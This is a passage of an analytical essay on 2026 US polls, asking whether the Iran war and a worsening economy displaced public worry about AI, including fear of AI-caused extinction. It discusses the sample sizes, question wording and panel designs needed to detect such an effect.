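The war makes a useful test because its start has an exact date. FOX 13 News' *Here's what most Americans say the country's top problem is* notes that Gallup finished its February interviews before the United States and Israel launched strikes on Iran on February 28, 2026. Gallup's next surveys show the war arriving in public opinion, along with a worsening economic outlook. The first four rows of the table give answers to an open question about the most important problem facing the country, and the last gives the share who thought the economy was getting worse, all from Gallup:

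| 2026 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War in the Middle East | 1% | under 0.5% | 5% | 8% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| Any economic problem | 28% | 25% | 32% | 32% | 37% | 36% | 28% |
| Immigration | 10% | 20% | 14% | 11% | 8% | 9% | 12% |
| Advancement of computers or technology | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | 1% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% | under 0.5% |
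| Economy getting worse | 62% | 62% | 66% | 73% | 76% | 72% | 67% |

Immigration was the only common answer that fell sharply as the war and the economy rose, from 20% to 11% in two months. Those concerns may have displaced it as a priority. But only 10% had named immigration in January, so February's figure may have been unusually high, in which case some of the fall would have happened without a war.

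YouGov interviewed 1,099 people about AI from March 31 to April 2, when the share of Gallup answers naming the war was near its peak. 18% were very concerned that AI would end the human race and 27% were somewhat concerned, compared with 16% and 27% in the last poll with the same wording, in June 2025. So concern was no lower than it had been the previous summer, despite a month of war and a much gloomier economy.

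A YouGov poll taken just before the war, between February 18 and March 1, found 41% of Americans concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. During the war, 45% were concerned about AI, but the difference is within the two polls' margins of error. The 41% is also not a reliable upper limit on concern about AI before the war. Logically, anyone who fears extinction by AI also fears extinction by a technology, but people don't answer surveys that logically, and "AI" may remind them of a frightening film when "technology" does not.

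These polls could easily have missed some displacement. If the 8% of Americans who named the war in April had previously been as concerned about AI as everyone else, and all of them had stopped being concerned, national concern would have fallen by less than four points, which is smaller than the poll's margin of error. The effects in the pandemic panels were much smaller.

AI use was also growing in the same months. The share of Americans who had used AI tools to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll. People who encountered AI more often may have found more reasons to fear it, and the war may have offset part of that increase in fear. To find out, we would need to compare the US with a similar country that had the same AI boom but no war.

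Polls from the second half of the year give little support to the idea that other crises displace concern about AI. In Gallup's polling, the share naming war in the Middle East rose again, to 5% in August and 7% in September. Quinnipiac's 73% also dates from September, as does YouGov's article *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reported that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. With a partisan gap that wide, a change of president might shift national concern about AI more than a war does.

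### A share too small to fall

Gallup asks Americans nearly every month, in an open question, to name the most important problem facing the country, so the answers might be used to look for other crises displacing concern about AI. The closest category to AI is the advancement of computers or technology. Under 0.5% of Americans named it in each month from January to July 2026 except April, when 1% did. The share was 1% again in August and September.

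The war does not seem to explain AI's absence from the list. Technology was already under 0.5% in January and February, before the war, so there was almost nothing for the war to displace. Technology reached 1% only once in the first half of the year, in the same month that the war peaked.

Gallup's poll could not detect a fall in a share this small. Gallup interviewed 1,200 people in July, so "under 0.5%" means fewer than six of them. If a crisis cut the number from five people to two, Gallup would print the same symbol in its table. Gallup would need to interview about 12,000 people before the crisis and another 12,000 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%.

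The category is another problem. "Advancement of computers/technology" presumably includes people who are upset about smartphones, and someone who answers "AI is taking our jobs" might be counted under unemployment. People can give more than one answer, but in July the answers added up to 133%, or about 1.3 per person, so a person's fifth or sixth concern would rarely be recorded.

Answers to this question show that AI is not at the front of people's minds, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people are worried about it. Climate change and the environment together also got no more than 1% in any of these months, even though pollsters have found widespread concern about both for decades.

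People can worry about AI without making it a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, a quarter thought human extinction because of AI was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% of all voters polled thought extinction likely and 6% put AI among their top two issues.

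These figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. AI was in the top two for about 7% of those who thought extinction likely and 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but voters who believed AI would probably kill everyone seem to have been barely more likely than others to call it a top issue.

The headline's "don't care" is too strong, since a voter can care about a third issue. Jain suggests that the danger remains theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change very quickly. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls gave little warning of how strongly voters would react once the Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*. If Jain is right, AI is a low priority because it seems remote, and it would be just as low a priority in a year without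 a war.

### Polls that put AI on a list

Polls are more informative when they list AI as an option, because respondents then don't have to think of it themselves. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* describes a poll on 39 issues by Blue Rose Research, political analyst David Shor's firm. AI ranked 29th in importance, above climate change, guns, abortion, child care and gas prices, and it had risen more over the past year than any other issue.

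Unlike Gallup's figure, a rank of 29th has room to fall as well as rise. If AI dropped to 36th in the month after a war began, that would be some evidence that the war had made AI a lower priority. A drop of only a place or two would mean little.

The rise in AI's rank also can't show what happened to fear of catastrophe. Voters may have come to care more about AI, or less about the issues it overtook. And much of the interest in AI seems to come from concern about jobs, since nearly four in five people in the poll were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI.

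A survey question that lists possible catastrophes would be a better test of crowding out, provided people can choose as many as they like. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked Americans which threats were most likely to cause human extinction and let them pick up to three. Nuclear war came first with 55%, followed by climate change with 34% and a pandemic with 26%. Because of that limit, people who added nuclear war in response to a new conflict might have to drop AI, even if it still frightened them.

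### No panel has followed worry about AI

All the polls above report averages, not changes within each person. No published panel survey appears to have tracked the same people's worry about AI catastrophe alongside their other worries. The panel surveys that could detect one worry displacing another within a person are all about climate change.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 American adults about AI in two batches. It interviewed 659 of them between February 17 and March 1, almost entirely before the strikes on Iran, and the other 671 between March 9 and 20. If the batches were random halves of the same sample and answered the same questions, comparing them would come close to an accidental experiment on how the first weeks of the war affected views on AI.

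The Annenberg Public Policy Center's published spring results combine the two batches, with breakdowns by party, age and use of AI. Someone with the raw data could separate the batches. But each has a margin of error of about five points, so a difference between them would have to be at least about seven points to be distinguishable from chance. People in the second batch also answered before most of the decline in the economic outlook.

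The Center asked 1,320 people some of the same questions in June and July. It reports totals for each survey but not how individuals' answers changed. Both samples come from a standing panel, as do Pew's, so some people may have answered the same question about AI more than once. If enough did, researchers could link their answers and look for change within each person. They would still need to know how worried those people were about the war, their finances and an AI catastrophe at each interview. Asking whether AI makes someone more concerned than excited is a poor way to measure worry about an AI catastrophe.
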